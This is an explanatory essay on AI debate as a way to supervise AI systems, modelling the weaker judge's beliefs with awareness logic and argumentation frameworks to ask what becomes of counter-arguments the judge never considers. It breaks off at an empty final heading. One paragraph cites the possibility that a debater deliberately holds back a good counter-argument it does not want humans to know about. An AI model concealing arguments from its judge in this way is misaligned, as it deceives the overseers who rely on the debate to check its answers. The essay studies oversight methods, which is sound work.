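# Modelling a debate judge's beliefs with awareness logic: what becomes of counter-arguments the judge never considers

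## AI debate, its judge and the idea of an unconsidered argument

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems in which two of them argue over a claim and a weaker judge, either a person or a less capable model, decides between them. Developers can use the verdict to train the debaters or to check their work. Awareness logic, which can be used to model the judge, is a family of formal models of reasoners who form beliefs only from what they have in mind. Logicians developed it because older models implied that people have far more beliefs than they do. A debate presents the judge with a few arguments and leaves out many others, so anyone who wants to predict or trust the verdict has to decide how to treat the arguments left out.

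### Why judge a debate and not the task

Most ways of teaching an AI system depend on a human who can recognise good work. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by how much that human can do. For some tasks, a person can demonstrate the right behaviour and the system imitates it. For others, the person cannot perform the task but can tell success from failure, as with a robot attempting a backflip. Other tasks are harder still, because an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. Another system could point out the flaw, but that criticism may rest on a mistake the person cannot see either, and so on. Debate continues this exchange between the two systems until they reach a statement simple enough for the human judge to check.

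Counting prime numbers is a clear example. Suppose one debater, Alice, states how many primes there are below some number so large that the judge could not count them. She must also state how many lie in the lower half of the range, and subtracting this from her total gives her figure for the upper half. If her total is wrong, her figure for at least one half is wrong too. Her opponent, Bob, picks the half he thinks is wrong, Alice splits that half again, and they continue until they disagree about a single number. The judge then tests whether that number is prime. Until that point, the judge has only had to add and subtract. If Alice told the truth at the start, Bob has no winning reply.

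Irving and colleagues prove a general version for a judge limited to polynomial-time computations, whose length grows manageably with the size of the question. If the debaters play perfectly, this judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a manageable amount of memory, however long it takes. If the judge instead checks a single answer with no opponent to attack it, the judge can settle only questions in NP, which most theorists believe is a much smaller class. Irving and colleagues offer the result as an analogy, not a forecast about human judges. It remains the core of the case for debate, and in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) the debaters again reduce a difficult question, step by step, to disagreements that a limited judge can resolve.

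Debate saves the judge work by leaving things out. In the prime-counting debate, the judge never looks at the halves that Bob did not challenge. More generally, the full reason for an answer is a huge tree of points, counterpoints and replies, and a debate follows one path through it. The hope is that this path can stand in for the tree, because a strong opponent would have taken a better branch if there were one. So even in a well-run debate, the judge is meant to consider only a small fraction of the arguments.

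### The protocol, and consultancy as the comparison

In the basic protocol, both debaters receive a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the question, answers and statements and names a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Training pushes each debater to maximise its own chance of winning, and because the game is zero-sum, any gain for one is an equal loss for the other. After training, developers can use the opening answer and skip the debate. The method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues regard as an empirical claim.

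Their everyday example is a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks.

The debaters in this design choose their own answers and may even choose the same one, but their rewards are opposed. Experimenters usually assign opposing answers to test directly whether the honest debater wins. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) gave two human debaters a short story that the judge could not read and a question about it. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The judge first stated a probability for each answer. The debaters then wrote their opening statements simultaneously, after which the judge and the debaters took turns until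 the judge chose to stop.

In that experiment, each debater received the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the judge finally gave to the debater's answer. If the judge stopped at 80% for answer A, A's defender scored about −0.32 and B's defender about −2.32. The judge's own score was the logarithm of the probability placed on the correct answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round. The debaters' reward therefore depended on how strongly the judge believed their answers, whereas in the 2018 protocol it depends on a verdict, which an instruction can cause to differ from what the judge believes.

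To learn whether the opponent in a debate adds anything, experimenters need a condition without one. Michael and colleagues use consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one of the two answers and the judge can ask questions. The expert has a 50% chance of being assigned the right answer, and may write twice as much per turn so that each round can hold as much argument as a round of debate. They intended consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method in which people rate a model's outputs and the model learns to produce what they rate highly. If the raters cannot distinguish true answers from ones that only sound true, the model learns to produce answers that sound true. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one chatbot's answer is in much the same position as the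 judge in consultancy.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, observe that consultancy can look artificially weak when the rules force a model to defend an answer it would not endorse, so they let their consultant argue for its own answer. Whichever answer the consultant defends, the judge has to think of a missing counter-argument alone or ask the question that brings it out, whereas in a debate the opponent gains by raising it. This difference seems to matter for people at least. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found that human judges became more accurate after debates but not after consultancies, with mixed results for weaker AI judges.

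### A judge who believes too much

To say what a missing argument does to the judge, one needs an account of what the judge believes. Logicians have a standard one. List the situations that the judge regards as possible, each of them a complete way things might be so far as the question goes. The judge believes a sentence exactly when it is true in every situation on the list. A judge who has no idea whether February is rainy in Bali keeps both rainy and dry situations on the list, and so believes neither that it is rainy nor that it is dry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* gives the definition in symbols:

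w ⊨ Bφ if and only if w′ ⊨ φ for every w′ such that w R w′.

Here w is the actual situation, R links it to the situations the judge regards as possible, ⊨ means "makes true", and Bφ means the judge believes the sentence φ.

The trouble shows up in three lines. Add some invented dates to the holiday debate:

1. The trip starts in three weeks.
2. An ordinary passport application takes six weeks.
3. An ordinary application made today will not produce a passport before the trip starts.

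Suppose the judge believes lines 1 and 2. Then both are true in every situation on the judge's list. Line 3 is true in any situation where lines 1 and 2 are true, so it is also true in every situation on the list. By the definition, the judge therefore believes line 3, even if the judge has never put the two dates together. By the same reasoning, the judge believes every logical truth and every consequence of the judge's beliefs, however remote. Philosophers call this result logical omniscience. Jaakko Hintikka, whose 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief* did much to found the subject, already saw that real people can know one thing and fail to see that another follows from it, particularly when the statements are complicated.

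Logical omniscience is a serious problem in a model of a debate judge because it removes the limit that makes debate necessary, though it may be an acceptable idealisation for most other purposes. Irving and colleagues imagine that after Bob's first move the judge may think Bali obviously right, "not remembering the passport issue". A logically omniscient judge who believed lines 1 and 2 could not be in that state, and would learn nothing from Alice's reminder of line 3. The same problem arises in their example of a debate over a mathematical proof thousands of pages long. Under the standard definition, a judge who accepts the axioms already believes every theorem, so there is nothing left to debate.

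Awareness logic adds a condition to the old definition of belief. In *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, Fagin and Halpern (1985) proposed logics of limited reasoning, in one of which a reasoner must be aware of a concept before having beliefs about it. What counted as belief under the old definition is now only implicit belief. An explicit belief is an implicit belief that the judge is also aware of. The judge's awareness set, the collection of things the judge has in mind, need not contain the consequences of its members. A judge with lines 1 and 2 in mind, but not line 3, explicitly believes 1 and 2 and believes 3 only implicitly. The judge is still logically omniscient with respect to implicit beliefs, but this is harmless because nobody expects the judge to act on them.

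Elliott (2018), in *Unawareness and Implicit Belief*, finds four uses of "awareness" in the literature: being able to entertain a possibility at all, consciously attending to it, having considered it in one's reasoning, and being able to derive it within a given time. The holiday judge can entertain the thought of a late passport but has not considered it. A judge who first meets category theory in the middle of a debate may be unable to entertain the claims at all. A reminder will help only the first judge. For debate, the most useful sense is usually what the judge has considered, though this leaves open whether the things considered are words, sentences or whole arguments.

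### Attack and defence

Awareness of sentences is not enough to model a judge who can change their mind. Because explicit belief is implicit belief plus awareness, making the judge aware of more sentences can turn implicit beliefs into explicit ones but can never remove an explicit belief. Learning new facts doesn't remove beliefs either, at least in the simplest version, where a new fact rules out situations and so can only add to the sentences that are true in all the remaining ones. But the judge who was sure of Bali loses that belief on hearing about the passport. To model this, some beliefs must rest on arguments, and other arguments must be able to defeat those arguments.

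In the holiday debate, Bob's opening argument is that Bali is warmer than Alaska, so Bali is the better choice. Alice's passport argument attacks it: an ordinary application will take too long, so Bali is out. Bob's expedited-service argument is that a faster service exists, so the slowness of the ordinary one does not rule Bali out. This attacks the passport argument and so defends the opening argument, although it contains nothing about beaches or the weather. Line 3 above stays true throughout. Bob attacks the step from "an ordinary application is too slow" to "Bali is out", which normally holds but which further information can cancel.

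A judge who considers only the opening argument accepts it, since nothing they are considering attacks it. If the judge also considers the passport argument, they drop Bali, and if they then consider the expedited service, they accept Bali again. The outcome depends on which arguments the judge considers, and it can reverse more than once as they consider more. Burrieza and Yuste-Ginel (2021), in *An Awareness Epistemic Framework for Belief, Argumentation and Their Dynamics*, build this dependence into awareness logic by letting the awareness set contain arguments. In their system, a group of arguments defends an argument when each of that argument's attackers is attacked by at least one member of the group. An attacker counts only if the judge is aware of it, believes its premises and accepts its steps.

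### Four ways for a counter-argument to have no effect

Suppose the judge decides for Bali and the passport argument plays no part in the verdict. This could happen in several quite different ways.

The judge may never have thought of the passport, or may have heard the argument, perhaps early in a long debate, and forgotten it. The logic assigns the same belief in both cases, because the argument is outside the judge's awareness at the moment of decision. Burrieza and Yuste-Ginel treat acquiring and forgetting an argument as opposite operations that change only the awareness set, so a judge who acquires a new argument and then forgets it ends up where they started. This is a strong idealisation, since a real judge might forget the argument but keep a vague unease about Bali. In a written debate, the judge can also easily recover a forgotten argument by rereading the transcript, which doesn't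 help with an argument nobody made.

A judge who rejects an argument is still aware of it. The judge may have heard the passport argument and think that the expedited service answers it, or simply think that ordinary passports arrive in a week. Burrieza and Yuste-Ginel remark that a reasoner can be aware of rather silly arguments without accepting them in any sense. The difference between rejecting an argument and never considering it matters when circumstances change. If news comes that the expedited service has closed, a judge who had rejected the passport argument because of that service immediately has reason to give up Bali, while a judge who never thought of passports still plans to go.

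Finally, the judge may consider an argument, find it convincing, and deliberately set it aside because the rules require it. In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice proposes Alaska, Bob counters with Bali, and Alice then switches to Hawaii. The judge may well come to agree that Hawaii is best, but they think Bob should still win, because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska and a debater who switches arguments admits defeat. Deleting Hawaii from the judge's awareness set would produce the right verdict for the wrong reason and misrepresent what the judge thinks.

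### What it means to say that an argument "does not count"

These cases make it risky to say, without explanation, that a counter-argument the judge never considered does not count. This could mean that the argument leaves the judge's belief unchanged, that the judge must ignore it under the rules of the debate, whatever the judge thinks of it, or that the claim deserves to stand because it is likely to be true, even though this objection went unheard. The following sections keep these three meanings apart because each needs different support. In awareness logic, the judge's belief stays unchanged by definition, but only observation can show whether actual judges behave that way. Whoever designs the debate decides whether to adopt a rule that the judge must ignore such arguments. Whether the claim deserves to stand depends on the arguments that exist, including those nobody has thought of,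 and on how likely the opponent was to find and use a good one.

The holiday debate shows how easily the judge's belief, the outcome under the rules and the facts can diverge. If the debate ends after Bob's first move, and neither Alice has mentioned the passport nor the judge thought of it, the judge's belief in Bali does not change. The rules may well treat Alice's silence as a concession. But if the traveller cannot get a passport in three weeks, they will not reach Bali. If the judge instead remembers the passport unprompted, the belief changes, but the rules may still forbid acting on it, and the traveller's chances of reaching Bali stay the same.

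A judge's belief can stay unmoved through a debate even when the claim does not deserve it, and both experiments and theory suggest that this matters. Michael and colleagues found that in 46% of the human debates where the judge chose wrongly, the debater defending the right answer had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. Better debaters should make fewer of these oversights, but UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes two possibilities that greater skill might not remove. A debater might hold back a good counter-argument because it does not want humans to know about it, or an argument might contain a flaw that neither debater can find with any feasible amount of computation. In both cases, the judge can consider everything in the debate, follow every rule and still believe something false.

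## Choosing what the judge is aware of: words, sentences or arguments

A judge can miss an argument because they lack a concept it needs, or because they know every word of it but have never put the words together. Whether a model can represent the second kind of judge depends on what the modeller puts in the awareness set. One common choice is a vocabulary, which cannot represent this judge, who already knows every word. Sets of sentences represent the judge better, and sets of arguments better still, but both require the modeller to specify more.

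### The logic of general awareness

Fagin and Halpern published the full version of their theory in 1987, and its central system is now known as the logic of general awareness. To the situations and the relation R of the standard account, they add an awareness function 𝒜, which assigns to each situation w the set 𝒜(w) of sentences the judge has in mind in w. Bφ now stands for implicit belief, and two further clauses define awareness, Aφ, and explicit belief, Xφ:

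w ⊨ Aφ if and only if φ ∈ 𝒜(w)

w ⊨ Xφ if and only if w ⊨ Aφ and w ⊨ Bφ.

Many papers in this field discuss knowledge, so they require the actual situation to be among those the reasoner regards as possible. Judges are often wrong, so a model of a judge should require only that the judge regards at least one situation as possible.

The awareness set can vary between situations because people may be unsure what somebody else has in mind. If Alice doesn't know whether the judge has remembered the passport, she considers possible both situations where the passport sentence is in the judge's awareness set and situations where it isn't. Modellers usually require the judge's awareness set to be the same in every situation the judge considers possible, so that the judge is never mistaken about what they are thinking of.

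The definition doesn't limit what 𝒜(w) may contain. Halpern and Rêgo's *Interactive Unawareness Revisited* mentions two quite different readings of "aware of φ". It can mean being familiar with all the basic sentences that make up φ, or being able to work out within a given time whether φ is true. The modeller has to pick a reading and restrict the awareness function to fit it.

### Awareness of a vocabulary

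A sentence is atomic if it is not built from smaller sentences with words such as "not", "and" or "if". In the vocabulary version of the logic, the judge has a stock of atomic sentences and is aware of a sentence φ exactly when every atomic sentence in φ belongs to that stock. The judge is therefore aware of a sentence whenever they are aware of its denial.

Economists favour this version. Schipper (2014), in *Awareness*, illustrates it with a firm whose shares are worth $100. Only the owner has thought of a possible lawsuit that would lower the price by $20, and only the buyer has thought of a possible innovation that would raise it by $20. Economists who ask whether the two will trade want both to reason faultlessly about everything they can conceive of, so that any surprising result comes from unawareness and not from a reasoning error.

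The vocabulary version has to assume that the judge reasons faultlessly, which is the wrong assumption for a debate judge. Under this version, a judge who explicitly believes φ and "if φ then ψ" must also explicitly believe ψ.

1. Both sentences are also implicit beliefs, so they are true in every situation the judge regards as possible.
2. ψ is then true in all those situations too, so the judge implicitly believes ψ.
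3. The judge is aware of "if φ then ψ", so every atomic sentence in it belongs to the vocabulary. That includes every atomic sentence in ψ, so the judge is aware of ψ.
4. The judge is aware of ψ and implicitly believes it, and therefore explicitly believes it.

If a conclusion follows from the judge's beliefs and contains only familiar atomic sentences, the judge explicitly believes it, however long the reasoning. Logicians call this closure under inference, here limited to the judge's vocabulary. Schipper's axioms for this kind of awareness include a similar rule for logical truths, under which a reasoner knows every logical truth they are aware of.

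The passport example shows the problem with defining awareness by vocabulary. Let t and s stand for lines 1 and 2 of the earlier example, the trip in three weeks and the six-week application, and let p stand for "an ordinary application made today will produce a passport before the trip starts". Line 3 is then "not p". Suppose the judge believes t and s, and also has p in mind because Bob's plan for Bali assumes it. The judge implicitly believes "not p", as before. Since t, s and p are all in the judge's vocabulary, the judge also believes "not p" explicitly, and so learns nothing from Alice's reminder.

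If the modeller removes p from the vocabulary until Alice speaks, the judge cannot even consider Bob's assumption that the passport will arrive. This describes someone who has no concept of a passport arriving in time, whereas the person in the story was only thinking about beaches. Schipper raises a similar doubt about the vocabulary version, asking whether unawareness is sometimes an inability to "connect various thoughts".

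Vocabulary awareness does fit a judge who doesn't know the subject. Halpern and Rêgo's example is a novice investor who has never heard of the price-earnings ratio, although it may matter to the decision to buy a stock. Such an investor may still know that a broker has thought of things they have not, and *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2018) extends the logic to express this. In a debate about medicine or tax law, a judge may well miss an argument because they don't know the terms. In most debates, though, the more troubling omission is an objection that the judge would have understood.

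### Awareness of particular sentences

If the awareness set can be any set of sentences, step 3 of the proof fails, because a judge can be aware of "if φ then ψ" without being aware of ψ. Lorini and Song point out in *A Computationally Grounded Logic of Awareness* that a reasoner in Fagin and Halpern's general system can be aware of "p and q" without being aware of "p or q".

Suppose the holiday judge's awareness set contains only t, s and p. As in the earlier example, the judge explicitly believes the two dates but not their consequence, because "not p" is not in the set. The judge is aware of p but does not believe it. When Alice says that the passport will be late, "not p" enters the set and immediately becomes an explicit belief. This is what should happen when someone points out a consequence the judge had overlooked.

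The same freedom lets awareness depend on the order of a sentence's parts. Schipper suggests that an awareness set could contain "φ and ψ" without "ψ and φ", to represent people who read a list of search results from the top and stop at the first satisfactory one. Nobody had worked the idea out at the time, but it could also model judges who tire before the end of a long transcript.

This freedom also makes the logic easy to fit to any judge after the fact. Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, prove that almost any set of beliefs has a model of this kind. Given any list of ordinary sentences that could all be true together, we can make the list the awareness set and let the judge regard only one situation as possible, in which everything on the list is true. The judge then explicitly believes exactly the sentences on the list. The logic alone therefore barely constrains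 which beliefs a judge will have, beyond requiring them to be consistent. To predict a judge's beliefs, we need a rule for filling the awareness set before the verdict is known, and the debate transcript is the natural place to look for one.

Unlike a bare list of the judge's beliefs, the model does include a forecast of what would happen if another sentence came to mind. Schipper is sceptical of such forecasts. On some accounts, implicit knowledge is what a person would know if they became aware of it, but becoming aware of something may also change their state of mind in other ways. For example, Alice's remark about the passport might also make the judge wonder what else Bob has forgotten.

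Probabilities cause a separate difficulty, which matters here because the judges in the experiment by Michael and colleagues reported probabilities, not plain beliefs. In the models that Halpern and Pucella examine, the probability of a sentence is the total probability of the situations in which it is true, whether or not the judge is aware of the sentence. The holiday judge therefore gives "not p" a probability of 1 before Alice has mentioned it. Halpern and Pucella show that this problem disappears if the judge can also give some probability to "impossible worlds", in which the laws of logic fail. But logic then no longer constrains the probabilities, except that each must lie between 0 and 1.

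### When the judge already has the claim in mind

Sentence awareness works in the passport example because the judge is unaware of line 3 until Alice says it. But the judge is always aware of the claim being debated, because the debaters begin by stating their answers. Suppose the question is whether an ordinary application will arrive in time, and Alice answers no and Bob yes. The awareness set then contains "not p" from the start. If the judge implicitly believes the two dates, then by Fagin and Halpern's definition the judge explicitly believes Alice's answer before she has argued for it, even without having thought of either date. The result is absurd in the debate about prime numbers, where a judge would believe the correct total on hearing it, because it is true in every situation.

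Kubono and Tojo (2025), in *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability in a Logic of Awareness*, found the same fault using the example of a geometry exam. The question is "Is angle x 30 degrees?" The solution ends by showing that two equal angles add up to 60 degrees, so each is 30. One student has forgotten the theorem about exterior angles that yields the 60, and so never thinks of that sum. But the student implicitly knows the theorem, and the question makes the student aware of the answer. By the 1987 definition, the student therefore explicitly knows that x is 30 degrees, without having thought of the sum. Kubono and Tojo note that the question "What is angle x?" would not have made the student aware of any particular answer. A debate judge is in the same position as the student asked about 30 degrees, because debaters always present a particular answer.

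Their repair treats situations as indistinguishable when they differ only in matters the student does not have in mind. Suppose that in the actual situation the two angles add up to 60 and x is 30. In a second situation they do not add up to 60, but x is still 30. In a third, x is not 30. A student who is not thinking of the sum cannot tell the first situation from the second, and somebody in the second could not rule out the third. Kubono and Tojo count a sentence as explicit knowledge only if the student is aware of it and it is true in every situation that can be reached through steps like these. These two steps lead to the third situation, so the student does not know that x is 30. A classmate who has the sum in mind does know it, because she can tell the first situation from the second.

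Epistemic internalism, the view that what justifies a belief must be available to the believer, offers a philosophical case for some such requirement, and *Awareness Logic* (Fernández-Fernández, 2019) connects it with the logic. If internalism is right, having the conclusion in mind isn't enough. One can then require awareness of every premise that supports the conclusion, or only of some.

Kubono and Tojo's December 2025 paper advances the vocabulary approach but leaves a gap. Their student fails because a premise is missing. If the student had every premise in mind and simply failed to combine them, the new definition would still count the conclusion as known, because explicit knowledge remains closed under inference within the vocabulary. Kubono and Tojo acknowledge this with the example of a chess player who knows all the rules but overlooks a checkmate, a case they leave outside their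 theory. A judge who misses a counter-argument made of familiar words is much more like the chess player than the student.

Fagin and Halpern's model doesn't represent which sentences support which, even when the right sentences are in the awareness set. Suppose two judges are both aware of t, s, "not p" and "a friend at the passport office says it will be late". One believes "not p" because of the dates, the other because of the friend. If Bob then shows that ordinary applications now take two weeks, only the first judge loses their reason for believing "not p". But the two judges can have the same awareness set and regard the same situations as possible, and then their models are identical.

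### Lorini's alternative: a base of explicit beliefs

*Rethinking Epistemic Logic with Belief Bases* (2018) objects that the notion of awareness is inherently ambiguous, and starts from a set of explicit beliefs instead. Lorini (2025) builds an account of arguments on this foundation in *An Epistemic Theory of Deductive Arguments*. Each reasoner has a belief base, which is a finite list of sentences, and explicitly believes exactly what is on the list. This agrees with Fagin and Halpern's definition if the awareness set is the base itself. The reasoner regards a situation as possible if everything in the base is true in it and it fits the background assumptions that all parties share, such as that nobody can be in Paris and Rome at once. Implicit belief keeps its earlier definition.

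Lorini then adds focused implicit belief, which is what the reasoner can deduce from part of the base. Suppose the holiday judge's base contains t, s and "Bali is warmer than Alaska", and the background rules out a six-week application arriving in three weeks. The judge can deduce "not p" when focusing on t and s, but can deduce nothing about the passport when focusing on s and the weather. The forgetful judge still believes that applications take six weeks, but that belief is out of focus. It no longer matters that the debaters have stated "not p" as an answer, because hearing a claim does not put it in the base.

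For Lorini, a set of sentences X is an argument for φ when four conditions hold:

- the reasoner explicitly believes everything in X;
- φ follows when the reasoner focuses on X;
- X does not lead to a contradiction;
- φ no longer follows if any sentence is removed from X.

The two dates together are an argument for "not p". The start date alone is not, because "not p" does not follow from it. The two dates plus the weather are not an argument either, because the weather is not needed to reach "not p". Unlike sentence awareness, Lorini's definition records which premises support a conclusion. If the judge stops believing s, the judge loses the argument from the dates but would keep an argument from the friend's testimony.

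Lorini proves that nobody can have an argument for a logical truth, because it follows without any premises. The same is true of anything the background already guarantees, so anyone modelling the prime-number debate this way would have to keep arithmetic out of the background and enter each calculated fact as a premise.

Lorini's example shows a more serious limitation for debate. Ann believes that Bob thinks her bicycle tyre is flat, and that if he thinks so he will fix it. She also believes that Bob thinks she does not mean to cycle to work, and that if he thinks so he will not fix it. Ann has an argument for each conclusion, but her four beliefs cannot all be true. No situation satisfies her whole base, so she implicitly believes everything. The same is true of any reasoner in Lorini's system who has arguments both for a claim and for its negation, because such a reasoner's base is always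 inconsistent.

Debate judges routinely hear arguments on both sides without contradicting themselves. They can accept that a warmer place is normally the better holiday, and also that a late passport normally rules a trip out. Lorini's definition doesn't allow for "normally", because it requires the premises of an argument to guarantee its conclusion. It is therefore too strict for a judge weighing ordinary reasons, but it suits one who checks strict deductions from stated premises, or one who has accepted two quotations from a document even though they cannot both be accurate.

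### Awareness of whole arguments

The remaining option is to put arguments into the awareness set, each with its premises, steps and conclusion. A judge can then be aware of t, s and "not p" without being aware of the argument that leads from the dates to the late passport. This option also distinguishes the two judges who agree for different reasons, because one has considered the argument from the dates and the other the argument from the friend.

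An argument can also include defeasible rules, which are cancellable steps like the one from a slow passport application to "Bali is out". A judge can therefore consider Bob's case for Bali and Alice's case against it without believing a contradiction. In Burrieza and Yuste-Ginel's logic, which arguments succeed then depends on how the arguments attack and defend one another.

Listing the arguments a judge is aware of takes far more work than listing words or sentences, because speeches are not already divided into arguments. The modeller has to decide where one argument ends and the next begins, whether a rephrased point is a new argument, and which unspoken premises to include. Two careful readers of the same transcript could draw up different lists and so disagree about whether the judge had considered a particular objection. The extra work seems worthwhile for debate, since what a judge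 fails to consider is usually an argument rather than a word.

### Which kind of awareness for which question

| Question about the judge | What to use | What the model then takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Do they understand the debaters' terms? | A vocabulary | They draw every conclusion that familiar terms can express |
| Would reminding them of an overlooked consequence change their belief? | Particular sentences | They believe any consequence of their beliefs as soon as it comes to mind |
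| Which premise does a strict deduction depend on? | Lorini's belief base | Premises guarantee conclusions, and consistent premises never support both sides |
| Would an objection they missed have changed their belief? | Whole arguments | Someone has divided the debate into arguments correctly |

A model of a debate on a specialist subject may need both a vocabulary and a set of arguments, since a judge cannot consider an argument whose terms they do not understand. The modeller should then settle the vocabulary first and include only arguments that the judge could understand.

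## Computing the judge's belief from the arguments considered

If the awareness set contains whole arguments, a modeller can calculate what the judge believes. In Burrieza and Yuste-Ginel's logic, the calculation starts with the arguments the judge has in mind and removes any that contain a bad step or a premise the judge doesn't believe. It then determines which of the remaining arguments defeat others, and the judge believes the conclusions of those that survive.

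A debate about a computer program shows how this works. One debater says that the program is correct and the other that it is not. The judge is a reviewer who can read the tests and the specification but has no time to verify the whole program. Four arguments could come up:

- a: The program passes its tests, so it is presumably correct.
- b: The tests omit empty input, so passing them is not a good reason here to think the program correct.
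- c: The specification excludes empty input, so the omission is not a good reason to distrust the tests.
- d: A trace of the program by hand gives a wrong output, so the program is presumably incorrect.

### Beliefs that need no argument

The logic grew out of a puzzle about circularity. Burrieza and Yuste-Ginel (2020) begin *Basic Beliefs and Argument-Based Beliefs in Awareness Epistemic Logic with Structured Arguments* with two plausible principles: what people believe should depend on how well their arguments hold up, and how well an argument holds up should depend on whether they believe its premises. When asked why they believe the program is correct, the reviewer gives argument a. When asked why they accept a, they say they believe that the program passes its tests. If that belief also needs an argument, the same question arises about that argument's premises, and so on without end.

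The solution is to let some beliefs stand without an argument, a view philosophers call foundationalism. Someone who walks into a classroom and sees three students believes that there are three students there, without inferring it from anything. Similarly, a reviewer who reads in the log that every test passed has a basic belief that the program passes its tests. Foundationalism suits debate well because the debaters are supposed to reduce their dispute to statements that the judge can check directly.

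A basic belief is only implicit until the judge is aware of the sentence believed, as in Fagin and Halpern's system. An argument-based belief is the conclusion of an argument that survives the counter-arguments the judge considers.

### What goes into the model

A model has six parts:

- W, a set of possible situations. The program is correct in some of them and incorrect in others.
- 𝓑, the situations in W that the judge regards as possible. There must be at least one. This set replaces the relation R of the earlier definitions, which a model of a single judge does not need.
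- 𝒪, the judge's awareness set, which now contains arguments.
- 𝒟, the defeasible rules that the judge accepts, such as the step from "the program passes its tests" to "the program is correct".
- n, a function that names rules. The name of a rule is an atomic sentence meaning "this rule applies here".
- A valuation, which fixes the atomic sentences that are true in each situation.

A rule can belong to 𝒟 only if its premises and conclusion could all be true together and the conclusion does not follow from the premises by logic alone.

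The simplest argument is a single sentence, written ⟨φ⟩, which serves as both premise and conclusion. Longer arguments add steps, either deductive (↠) or defeasible (⇒). Let T stand for "the program passes its tests", C for "the program is correct", E for "the tests omit empty input", S for "the specification excludes empty input" and H for "a trace by hand gives a wrong output". With ¬ for "not", the four arguments are:

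a = ⟨⟨T⟩ ⇒ C⟩

b = ⟨⟨E⟩ ⇒ ¬r₁⟩

c = ⟨⟨S⟩ ⇒ ¬r₂⟩

d = ⟨⟨H⟩ ⇒ ¬C⟩

Here r₁ names the rule that leads from T to C, and r₂ names the rule that leads from E to ¬r₁. Naming the rules allows one argument to be about a step in another. The conclusion of argument b is only that passing these tests is not a good reason to think the program is correct, so the program could still be correct.

### Three filters

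An argument enters the calculation only if it meets three conditions. The judge must be aware of it, meaning it belongs to 𝒪. It must be well-shaped, meaning every deductive step is valid and every defeasible step uses a rule in 𝒟. The judge must also believe its premises, meaning each premise is true in every situation in 𝓑.

Argument b could fail any of these. The judge may never have thought about empty input, or may have thought about it but see no reason why one untested case should matter, in which case the rule from E to ¬r₁ is not in 𝒟. Or the judge may believe that the tests do cover empty input. In all three cases b is excluded, which leaves a without an objection. The cases differ only in what would change the judge's mind, since merely raising the objection helps only if the judge had not thought of it.

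The filter on premises is all or nothing, so b drops out if the judge considers possible even one situation in which the tests cover empty input. A judge who thinks it very likely, but not certain, that the tests omit empty input goes on believing that the program is correct, just like a judge who finds the idea absurd. A real judge would surely become less confident. Modelling judges who report probabilities would require something finer than this filter.

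Burrieza and Yuste-Ginel added the premise filter in 2021. In their 2020 version, an argument with a doubtful premise stays in the calculation but ranks below arguments whose premises the judge believes, and an attack fails if the attacker ranks below its target. In their example, a researcher assesses a report that argues from some data to a claim. An objection that her team was dishonest fails because she believes the team is honest. Another objection is that a measuring device was defective, which would make the data wrong. She thinks this is possible and isn't sure of the data either, so the objection doesn't rank below the report's argument. The attack therefore succeeds, and she suspends judgement on the claim.

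This seems sensible, but by the same definitions she also comes to believe that the data are wrong, because nothing she considers defeats the argument from the defective device. She believes this even though she regards the defect as only a possibility. The 2021 version presents the premise filter as a simplification, but the filter also prevents this odd result. It removes both arguments at the start, so she has no belief about either the data or the claim.

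### Which arguments defeat which

The arguments that pass the filters can defeat one another in two ways. One is an undercut, which attacks a defeasible step by concluding that the rule used in that step does not apply. Argument b undercuts a because a uses the rule named r₁ and b concludes ¬r₁. Argument b would also undercut any longer argument that contained a.

One argument rebuts another when its conclusion is inconsistent with the conclusion of the other argument or of some part of it. An argument made entirely of deductive steps cannot be rebutted, and an argument with a defeasible step cannot rebut a purely deductive part of another argument. Arguments a and d each use a defeasible step and have contradictory conclusions, so they rebut each other.

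The result would be different if the judge took the hand trace as a proof. Suppose the judge believes that the program returns 7 on some input, and that a correct program would not return 7 there. These beliefs deductively imply that the program is incorrect. This version of d defeats a, and a cannot defeat it. Nothing can defeat a purely deductive argument that passes the filters, since its conclusion is true in every situation the judge regards as possible. So the outcome of a debate in the model can depend on whether the modeller writes a step as ↠ or ⇒.

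Undercuts have no ranking condition in the 2021 version. Burrieza and Yuste-Ginel had worried about this earlier, using an example from the philosopher John Pollock. Someone sees an object that looks red and concludes that it is red. Another person suggests that a red light may be shining on it. If the first person believes that there is no red light, this suggestion should not undercut the conclusion. The 2020 version ensured this by ranking premises, and the 2021 version does so by using the premise filter to exclude the suggestion.

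### From defeat to belief

The judge accepts the arguments in the grounded extension. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) sets out the calculation, which starts with the empty set, E₀. At each round, Eₖ₊₁ contains every argument that Eₖ defends, meaning that for each of the argument's attackers, Eₖ contains an argument that attacks that attacker. The calculation stops when a round changes nothing. Arguments with no attackers enter in the first round, because they need no defence. The arguments they defend enter in the second round, and so on.

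By definition, the judge believes φ on the basis of argument α exactly when α is in the grounded extension and has φ as its conclusion.

Suppose an argument for a claim passes all three filters, but every argument that would defeat it fails at least one.

1. None of the arguments left in the calculation defeats the argument for the claim.
2. The empty set therefore defends it, so it enters in the first round.
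3. Later rounds only add arguments, so it stays in.
4. The judge believes the claim on the basis of this argument.

The awareness filter excludes any counter-argument that the judge never considers, so the judge's belief is the same as if that counter-argument did not exist. This holds however strong the counter-argument is and however easily the judge would have accepted it. The proof applies only to the belief that the logic assigns, not to the program itself or a real reviewer's confidence in it.

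### Four reviewers of the same program

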